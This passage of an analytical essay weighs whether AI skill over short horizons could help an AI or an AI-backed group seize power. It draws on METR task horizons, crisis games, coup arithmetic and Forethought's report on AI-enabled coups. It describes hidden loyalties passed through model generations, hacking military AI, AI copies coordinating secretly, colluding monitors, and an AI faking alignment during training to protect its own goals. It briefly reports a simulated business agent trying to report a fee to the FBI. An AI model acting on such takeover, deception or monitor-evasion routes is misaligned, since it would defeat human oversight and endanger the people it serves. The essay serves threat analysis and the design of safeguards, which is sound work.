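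If this explanation is right, agents fall behind over longer periods because they run out of ideas, not because they lose track of what they are doing. Better models would then gain most over long periods, when the remaining improvements are harder to find. The speedrun offers some evidence of this, since older models levelled off almost immediately while newer ones kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. METR (2026) also gives reasons to think that new models generally make the most difference at high budgets.

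### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's best-known measure is the *task time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the curve is

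p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t80 = h / 4^(1/β).

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes when METR first tested it, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58, and on the same curve the model's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. That last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it. But it shows how much the horizon depends on the reliability required. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar. It is especially low for a struggle in which one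 failed step can end the attempt.

| Model | Released | 50% task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These figures come from Lee (2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* also reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five hours to 66. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model can't do, and it was running out of them. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, estimated at about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

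On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new version includes tasks that would take people far longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), Faisal, relying on a report in The Information, writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He reports that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

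### A long task is not a distant goal

METR's task time horizon measures how much connected work a model can get through before it goes wrong. A model with a horizon of a week can't necessarily predict what will happen a week ahead, since a programmer gets feedback every few minutes, when the code fails to run. The model doesn't necessarily work for a week either, because agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

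The length of a task is different from how far ahead a forecast looks and how long an action takes to pay off. A president can finish the short task of choosing an army commander in an afternoon and learn only three years later, during a coup, that it was the wrong choice. An analyst who spends a week working out how parliament will vote the day after the work ends has a long task but needs to see only one day ahead by the end of it.

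The measure is also weak evidence about whether AI is worse than people at long tasks in particular. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, but presumably people do too. METR sets the scale using the times from people's successful attempts, so the measure doesn't count people's failures. RE-Bench and the speedrun are better evidence of a gap because they include people's results on the same problems.

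METR's tasks, whether short or long, don't resemble a struggle for power. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. All of METR's tasks can be scored by a computer, few require careful use of a limited resource, few penalize mistakes, and none involves another agent. METR expects tasks to be harder when they require competing or cooperating with others. So a model that reliably completed half-hour software tasks might still do poorly in a half-hour contest with an intelligent opponent.

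### Length or judgement

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents on the company's own research work.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between March and October, the gap between shorter and longer tasks narrowed in relative terms but not in percentage points. Agents completed the longer tasks 57% as often as the shorter ones in March and 76% as often in October, but the difference in success rates was 10 percentage points in March and 11 in October. Success varied more by type of work than between these two task lengths. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which can go on for days, and 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. These figures are OpenAI's estimates of how well its own products work.

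Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from such data. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far below what METR's trend would suggest. Unclear requests may explain part of the difference. If 15% of requests were too unclear for anyone to fulfil, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam tries to adjust for this in OpenAI's case. Company staff also know their own code, so they need less time for a task than the outsiders METR pays, which makes the same task look shorter. But these two effects probably don't explain the whole difference.

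In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work that is long and hard to score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper. The two papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

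The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted the agents would get stuck on technical errors. The agents' judgement was much worse. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither used half its budget. Across fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

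This bears on the idea that a planner can make up for poor foresight by correcting course along the way, because these agents got plenty of feedback, much of it accurate, and hardly changed direction. But the experiment covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The original research also took months, and no human team tried the task in the same six days. So the agents fell short of a high standard, but people might not have done better in the same time.

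METR's November update suggests that task length isn't the only thing limiting AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the AI-designed evaluations METR's staff looked at was useful to them, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument needn't take long. Developers can train a model by trial and error most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Long projects tend to include more decisions that nobody can check quickly, so some of the apparent weakness on them may be weakness at judgement.

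If so, AI's advantage in a short contest is also in doubt, because some of the decisions in one may have no automatic scorer. For example, someone might have five minutes to judge whether a wavering general is bluffing.

An AI-backed group could leave such decisions to people. METR spent nearly three months inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to three times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but staff said they mainly used AI as an assistant, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People and AI working together may therefore have no such gap, or a much smaller one, even though AI agents working alone still have it.

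### Forecasting and running a business

Forecasting tests come closer to strategy, because nobody can look up the answer. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks AI models and people for probabilities of future events. It grades them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the best human forecasters in the test, who had exceptional records, scored 0.081. The best model scored 0.101, ahead of the general public. The institute projected that models would match the top forecasters around the end of 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028.

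To see whether AI falls further behind people as questions get more distant, one would plot each side's lead over a simple baseline against the number of days until the answer is known. An overall score can't show this because it combines questions at all distances. If Barak and Edelman are right, AI's advantage over people would be largest at middle distances. Long horizons are hard to test because by the time a five-year question resolves, the model that answered it will be obsolete.

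Simulations can test AI systems on months-long tasks without taking months to run. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time, ordering stock and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average over five runs, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. But in its worst run, the same model finished with less than it started with. Models sometimes misread a delivery date and never recovered, and in one case a model tried to report the business's daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns had no clear connection to when a model's memory filled up.

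In this test, the AI's weakness over long periods was reliability rather than average skill. Someone with many vending machines may accept one failed run out of five, but a conspiracy usually gets only one run. Later models did much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in a second version of the test that lasts a simulated year, although Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000.

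### Crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be quite different. Of the 21 games, 12 had a deadline and nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. Leaving out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself, the results were:

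| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude did better in the longer games and GPT-5.2 in the shorter ones, so the models showed no common tendency to be strongest at short horizons. The design couldn't have revealed one anyway, because only AI models played and every game had a winner, so their average win rate had to be 50% at any length. The samples are also tiny, and Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. The open-ended games lasted about 22 turns on average and the others about 11, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of horizons.

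The most interesting mistakes were about the next turn. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint, so its opponents came to expect it and were unprepared when GPT-5.2 escalated sharply as a deadline approached. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 but mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness and lost. Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but predicted that none would come. Reacting within seconds would not have helped Claude or Gemini, because each had misjudged what its opponent would do.

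The models sometimes became less aggressive, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing badly. That could be a serious weakness in consolidating power, when a new ruler has to offer allies something, although a nuclear crisis is a poor test of how a model would treat its allies.

Earlier studies did include people. In one that Payne cites, a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses also changed easily with the wording of the scenario. These results show a difference in style but don't establish which side would have won.

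In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 online games against people in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. But Meta had built it specifically for Diplomacy, and players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn. People also play Diplomacy by post or email over months, and the 2022 result doesn't show how Cicero would have done in those longer games.

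### The missing contest

On technical work with a checkable result, AI systems do better at short horizons than at long ones, but the gap seems to be closing. Agents used to fall behind people within a working day, and recent ones can complete some tasks that take a person a week. Where success depends on judgement, agents often do worse than people even on short tasks. The gap is largely unmeasured for contests against people, which matter most for taking power. Even in hacking, where AI models have shown skill on practice networks, nobody was defending those networks.

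Chess is the closest thing to a proper test, because people and machines have played the same game at different speeds. In 1994 computer programs beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in fast games, when he was still clearly stronger in slow ones. IBM's Deep Blue won a slow match against him in 1997, so the gap lasted about three years. But chess differs from a contest for power because both players can see the whole board and neither has to persuade anyone.

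Outside board games, nobody seems to have published a trial in which AI and people compete in the same adversarial contest at several durations. Such a trial could use an invented game of alliances, in which players recruit supporters with hidden loyalties, decide when to try to take control, and then have to keep it. Teams of people, AI systems and mixed teams would play versions lasting an hour, a day, a week and three months, with equal budgets. Some games would have the same number of moves at every length, so that a longer game only gave players more time to think, while others would have more moves the longer they lasted, so that more unexpected events could upset a plan.

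The organisers could also make the teams swap places just before the bid for control, to separate weak preparation from weak consolidation, which a single win rate would mix together. If AI teams won from positions that people had built but lost from their own, their weakness would be preparation. If they won control from both kinds of position and then lost it, their weakness would be consolidation.

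Suppose the AI teams' true win rates in such a trial were 60% in one-hour games and 50% in three-month games. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need nearly 400 games of each length. The AI teams could play them all at once, but hundreds of human teams would have to play for three months, against models that might be out of date before the games ended.

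## Would short-horizon superiority be enough for an AI or an AI-backed group?

Until somebody runs such a trial, the earlier formula for the chance of taking and keeping power can at least show where an advantage in the short contest would matter:

P = p(position) × p(winning the decisive phase) × p(keeping power).

As an illustration, if a group has a 10% chance of reaching a workable position and a 50% chance at each of the other two steps, its overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%.

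| What changes | Position | Winning | Keeping | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Perfect play in the decisive phase | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Perfect play from the first open move onward | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| A much better chance of a position | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |

Perfect play in the decisive phase only doubles the group's chance of success, while raising its chance of getting into position to make a first open move from 10% to 50% makes success five times as likely. Even a group that won every contest after that move would succeed only 10% of the time, because it would otherwise never be in a position to make the move.

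Doubling the chance of success means more to people who are already well placed. A defence minister who is sure of having a position starts with a 25% chance if the other numbers are the same, and perfect play raises that to 50%.

Better odds would also lead more groups to try. Suppose 20 groups a decade would try at odds of 2.5%, and 60 would try at 5%. A skill that doubled each group's chance from 2.5% to 5% would then raise the expected number of successful seizures per decade sixfold, from 0.5 to 3.

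An AI-backed group can start with power that an AI acting for itself lacks. The group may include a president, a general or the head of an AI company, who reached that position without AI's help. The AI has no rank and no long-standing contacts in the army. The group's prospects depend on how much AI adds to the positions its members already hold, whereas the AI first has to gain a position.

### Position without a plan

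People may give an AI a position from which it could seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They expect competition to push armies and AI companies to automate. Governments might also automate to improve services, or because a leader wants staff who don't argue. A war scare or a pandemic could speed this up, with little scrutiny. The AI wouldn't have to plan any of it, much as most officers who led coups didn't join the army to do so.

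An AI can have a job in an army without having power there. A system that schedules lorries has access to a lot of information, and drivers follow its timetable because it works, but they would presumably stop if it sent them to surround parliament. An AI that controls armed machines directly is in a much stronger position, because it doesn't need anyone to believe or obey it.

An AI adviser falls somewhere in between. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI system for strategic advice. Plotters take it over and use it to tell them all at once that the coup already has broad support. If coups are coordination games, that is close to the ideal message, since each officer trusts the adviser and knows that the others consult it too. The coup could still fail quickly if a well-known general denied the claim on television. An AI acting for itself would also need to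 name someone for the officers to obey, and it is hard to see who that would be.

Operators can take an AI's position away more easily than a president can dismiss a popular general. A company can replace one model with another in an afternoon if it doesn't yet depend on the first. An army that has retired the people who used to do the work may soon come to depend on its AI.

Paul Christiano, in his exchange with Barak and Edelman, also offered an answer to Edelman's puzzle about an AI that makes no plans to disempower people but does it when it gets the chance. He described how training might produce such an AI by accident. If an AI in training happens to have a long-term goal of its own, behaving exactly as its trainers want is a good way to stop them from changing that goal. Christiano thought this could happen even if the AI was worse than people at long-range reasoning. He put the chance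 at about 25% that it would become a serious problem, soon enough to matter, and resist simple attempts to fix it.

If he is right, the AI would prepare by doing its job well, which also persuades people to give it more important jobs. A colonel who wants power has to sound out other colonels, but this AI would only have to keep working and recognise an opportunity when it came, which takes patience but very little foresight.

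Edelman, posting as benedelman, called the story speculative but plausible. One of his reasons for doubt was that an AI with its own agenda has to work out anew in each training task how to please its trainers. An AI that simply wants to do the task can build up that knowledge over the whole of training, so he expected it to perform better and be favoured by training. That seems a fair point about which kind of AI is more likely, but it doesn't help much with recognising one that has its own agenda, since both would behave well.

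### What an AI-enabled coup would require

Forethought's report is mainly about AI-backed groups. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at strategic planning as well as at hacking, persuasion and weapons design, so it can't settle whether short-horizon superiority would be enough. We can still ask which of the routes to power it describes would remain open if the AI excelled only over hours or days.

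The report describes three dangers. The most basic is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, but a machine might obey any order from one person. This could begin without a plot. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict.

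Another danger is hidden loyalty, in which an AI seems to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. The head of an AI company might order its systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and have each generation do the same to its successor, until an army buys one of these systems. Forethought thinks this would be very difficult today because the methods are crude and easy to discover, and too many employees would have to help. It would become easier if AI systems did most of the company's research, because fewer people would be there to notice.

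The last danger is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than what anyone else in the country has. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought expects the gap in capability to grow if AI speeds up AI research.

The report's routes to a coup combine these dangers in different ways, and they differ a lot in who has to do the preparing.

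| Route | What has to exist first | Who prepares it |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders the machines to act | An army that relies heavily on autonomous weapons | Mostly the state, for its own defence |
| Machines act on a hidden loyalty | The same, plus a loyalty that has survived every inspection | The plotters, long before the army buys anything |
| Plotters hack the machines | The same kind of army, with flaws that many machines share | Mostly the state, without meaning to |
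| Plotters build a secret force | Automated factories and a large lead in weapons research | The plotters |
| An ordinary coup with AI advice | A position inside the state | The plotters, or just their careers |

Seizing power through a leader's orders or through hacking fits the strong thesis best. In both cases, the state does years of preparation for other purposes, and the plotters need only a short period of superiority at the end. A president whose robots already put his orders above the law might need hardly any superiority. But neither route is possible until armies have replaced many soldiers with fully autonomous machines.

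Hidden loyalty takes much longer. If each new generation of systems carries a 20% risk that somebody discovers the loyalty, the secret has only a 41% chance of surviving four generations. Each step could be short, but the plotter has to keep the secret for years and gains nothing until the end. A private force would also be hard to hide, though Forethought argues that automated design and manufacturing could make the build-up far faster than any before.

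A coup might not require a fully automated army. Davidson told Filan in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP that it could be enough if 10% of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This follows from the coordination account of coups, in which a determined minority can win if everyone else waits. Designing machines to stand down when they are unsure who is in charge seems cautious, but it could let whoever controls the few that don't stand down win.

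AI might help most after a group has seized power. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back amid widespread discontent, because it couldn't run the country without other people's cooperation. He thinks a junta with capable enough AI could replace those people, as well as its own allies, who are the people most likely to overthrow a dictator. That would raise the third factor in the calculation more than skill in a series of palace confrontations could, but only if AI could do most of the work of running a country, which takes more than superiority in a short contest.

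A ruler who replaced his human allies with AI systems would depend on them completely. Forethought points out that a group might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear to be loyal, and hold power until those systems took it away. The group would then have done the AI's preparation for it, including the part that requires a human in public view.

### Do copies have a coordination problem?

Copies of one AI model might find it easier than human plotters to learn whether others would join them. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A reader replying to *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* argues that copies would work together far more coherently than any corporation, because they could pass skills and knowledge to one another directly instead of having to talk and write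 as people do.

Copies would also save an AI-backed group from recruiting people. Suppose each human member of a plot has a 1% chance per month of giving it away. A plot of 50 people has about a 5% chance of staying secret for six months, and a plot of five has a 74% chance. AI systems that could do the work of the other 45 would help the group greatly during preparation, before any short contest began. The benefit disappears if the systems report their users, which is one reason Forethought wants AI systems to alert several independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup.

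Copies acting for themselves may not find it so easy to conspire. In the earlier model of a coup, the officers all follow the same rule, but with a joining cost of 0.6 they overthrow only regimes with a strength below 0.4, because none of them can tell how many others will join. Copies that saw different parts of the situation would have the same problem, even with identical characters.

They could escape it if each copy concludes that all the others will choose the same cutoff it does, because they think exactly as it does. Each copy would then look for the cutoff that works best if everyone uses it. With tiny errors, that means joining against any regime with a strength below about 1, since a coup that everyone joins will succeed. The threshold rises from 0.4 to almost 1 without any communication between the copies. Officers can't rely on this reasoning because they know their colleagues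 think differently.

This would be a great advantage, but real systems may not meet the conditions for it. The copies have to expect one another to reason this way and recognise that they are in the same situation despite having different instructions and information. They also have to benefit from the same outcome. Even identical copies are rivals if each pursues a high score on its own task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated only to a limited extent.

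Having many copies also makes a secret harder to keep. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 1% chance per month of revealing what it was waiting for, the chance that none would do so in a given month would be less than one in 20,000. Copies' mistakes probably aren't independent, so the real chance of keeping the secret would be higher. But once one copy revealed it, the operators would know exactly which other systems to suspect, whereas police who catch one conspirator still have to find out who the others are.

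### Whose side would the defenders' AI take?

Defenders will have AI too. Barak and Edelman argue that researchers have concentrated on giving AI systems good goals and have neglected prevention and deterrence, two older ways of dealing with dangerous people. Short-horizon AI could help with prevention, for example by helping people write much more software that is mathematically proven to be secure, which would also protect against human criminals. Barak and Edelman also suggest using AI systems restricted to short horizons to monitor other AIs.

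If they are right, a hostile AI's speed over a period of hours would give it little advantage, because the defenders would be just as fast. benedelman adds that methods people already use against each other, including mutually assured destruction, could hold back a hostile AI that wasn't much more capable than its opponents. But deterrence only works on an opponent that cares about what happens later. An AI that cared only about the next hour would have little reason to fear punishment next week, and perhaps little reason to want control of a country.

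Christiano thought they greatly underestimated how hard this would be. If AI systems are superhuman at short tasks, people will need AI help to contain other AIs, and the AIs that help may have the same faults as the ones they are guarding against and might join them. He contrasted this with ordinary crime, where most people want the law to hold. In the case he feared, AI systems would do nearly all the work in a society, and none of them would care how it turned out for people.

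He conceded part of the argument about prevention, saying that computer security might be an unusual field in which a defender can beat a much more capable attacker, although he didn't think that was true yet. He worried more about anything that would be harder to secure than software. Another critic of Barak and Edelman noted that defenders would also have to tell their systems precisely what counts as an attack, which isn't easy.

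Edelman asked whether Christiano was assuming that the defending systems had long-term goals of their own. Christiano said yes. If the most effective systems all had such goals, and could all get what they wanted together, the contest would be between those systems and everyone else. Elsewhere in the discussion, Edelman argued that this would require hidden goals to appear in practically every system. Christiano agreed that things would be much better if hidden goals were less widespread, which he thought more likely, but said people might still be unable to tell which systems had them.

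Doubt about which AI systems to trust may be enough to spoil a defence. The Soviet committee of 1991 gave up when it began to doubt its own troops, and a government that suspected a fifth of its AI systems, without knowing which fifth, might also hesitate to use any of them. A hostile AI couldn't be sure which systems would support it either. Much depends on how closely the defenders' systems are related. If five monitoring systems each have an independent 10% chance of failing to stop an attack, all five will fail about once in 100,000 attacks, compared with once in ten if they are copies that fail together.

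Edelman's question of why an AI would succeed where people with the same tools would not is still a good one. An AI can act without waiting for anyone and work in many institutions at once, and the defenders may be using copies of it. People have rank, can promise supporters jobs and money, and are much more likely to be recognised as a government. An AI-backed group seems more likely than an AI alone to take a state while armies and ministries are still mostly human. The AI's special advantage depends on the defenders relying heavily on systems like it, and even then a group to which those systems were secretly loyal could have much the same advantage.

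### Slow permission

A defender with equally good AI may still be slower, because somebody has to approve what it does. Suppose an attack takes three hours, and the government's systems detect it after five minutes. If the response needs a minister's permission and it takes an hour to reach the minister, the government has nearly two hours left to act. If the decision has to go through a committee that takes four hours to convene, the attack will be over before the committee meets.

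The obvious remedy is to authorize security systems in advance to take some actions, such as suspending an account or disconnecting a machine. This is fairly safe if the actions are easy to undo. But the more a government lets its systems do without asking, the better placed they are to seize power. A defensive AI that could arrest officers by itself within minutes, for example, would be in an excellent position to stage a coup.

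Slow human decisions can also work against the attacker. An AI-backed group that needs three colonels to move their troops has to wait for them, however fast its AI is. South Korea's soldiers were slow to clear the Assembly in 2024, and the members used the time to vote. When an attack needs people's consent, every delay helps the defenders. Delay hurts them only when they need human approval to respond to an automated attack.

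### One country or the whole world

Almost all the evidence about coups concerns power over one state. An AI-backed group may want nothing more. For an AI acting for itself, one state might be worth little, since other governments would still have armies, nuclear weapons and their own AI systems. They would also have a strong reason to fight. A country can often live with a neighbour's new dictator, but a credible agreement is much harder to reach with an AI that has just overthrown a government.

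A few quick victories would not give an AI control of the world. If it had to defeat five major powers one after another and had an even chance against each, it would succeed about 3% of the time. Its odds would be better if each victory made the next one easier, and Forethought thinks something like this is possible. Very rapid progress in AI might make one country far stronger than all the others, and whoever seized that country could then dominate the rest. This makes a coup in the United States, or perhaps later in China, much more dangerous than one elsewhere. But growing from one state into a dominant power would take an industrial and military build-up, which is a long project even if AI shortens it.

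An AI also needs electricity, cooling, replacement parts and chips. The most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines that only one Dutch company makes. These needs matter little in a contest that lasts an afternoon, unless the defenders can shut off the power, but they matter a lot over the following years as the AI's hardware wears out.

People could use this dependence as leverage only if they stopped work together. Power station workers have kept the lights on under many governments they hated, because they needed their wages and one person's refusal would have achieved nothing. So an AI might not need willing supporters, only a population that couldn't organise a strike. An AI-backed group would have it easier, because it could use the existing state to pay people and give them orders. But it might still lose its chip imports if other countries refused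 to trade.

Robots would eventually weaken this constraint. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could cost less than $1 with mass production. It also notes that robots able to match people at every task would first need significant technical progress. Until then, an AI that destroyed or drove away its human workers would probably destroy itself too.

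### What safeguards should target

In the three-factor calculation, halving any factor halves the overall chance, but some factors may be easier to reduce than others. If AI becomes far better than people over hours, defenders will find it hardest to compete in the decisive phase, and they will have to do so during a crisis. Years earlier, they can limit which positions AI holds and check that the limits are working. People could still give a powerful position to an AI that learned only from short tasks, so restricting AI to short horizons, as Barak and Edelman propose, wouldn't be enough without limits on where people put it.

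Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could ensure this by keeping a human chain of command, so that a general could reach large numbers of machines only through subordinates who might refuse. It could also require several people to approve large operations and let a court veto unlawful ones. More speculatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leaving human soldiers to deal with any human insurrection. Plotters would then still be unsure, as they have always been, whether the army would follow them.

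Delays would help for the same reason. If an order to send autonomous forces into the capital took effect only after 12 hours, and the legislature learned of it immediately, a few hours of superiority would be worth much less. The rule would need an exception for real invasions, and a president planning a self-coup would try to use it. Any delay should apply only to orders that extend someone's control, because a delay on shutting machines down would mostly help the attacker.

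Some safeguards help against one of the two actors and do little, or even harm, against the other.

| Safeguard | Against an AI-backed group | Against an AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve large orders | Plotters have to recruit or deceive more people | Works only if the machines can't act without approval |
| Machines do nothing when authority is disputed | May let a small loyal minority win | Helps, if the machines really do stand down |
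| Several companies supply the AI | One company's hidden loyalty isn't enough | Helps unless the systems share a fault |
| Many people have access to the best AI | Nobody has exclusive access | Puts a dangerous system in more places |
| A hard-wired off switch | Depends on who holds it | Helps, if people notice in time |

The conflict over access is probably the most serious. Forethought wants governments to avoid putting all advanced AI development into a single project, because nobody could check whoever ran it. It accepts that a single project might reduce racing and make it harder for thieves to steal AI systems or for the systems to escape. A government that worried only about AI acting for itself might therefore choose the single project and make a coup by the project's director much easier. Forethought's compromise is to share the most dangerous capabilities with auditors, legislators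 and several parts of government, but not with the general public.

Powerful people can remove safeguards, and a president who wants a loyal robot army will be able to cite military readiness as a reason. Forethought answers that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would take an easy chance but wouldn't spend years creating one. A rule that a determined plotter could eventually dismantle may still stop these opportunists. It would also force the plotter to begin with a slow, visible campaign against the rule, which gives everyone else time to object.
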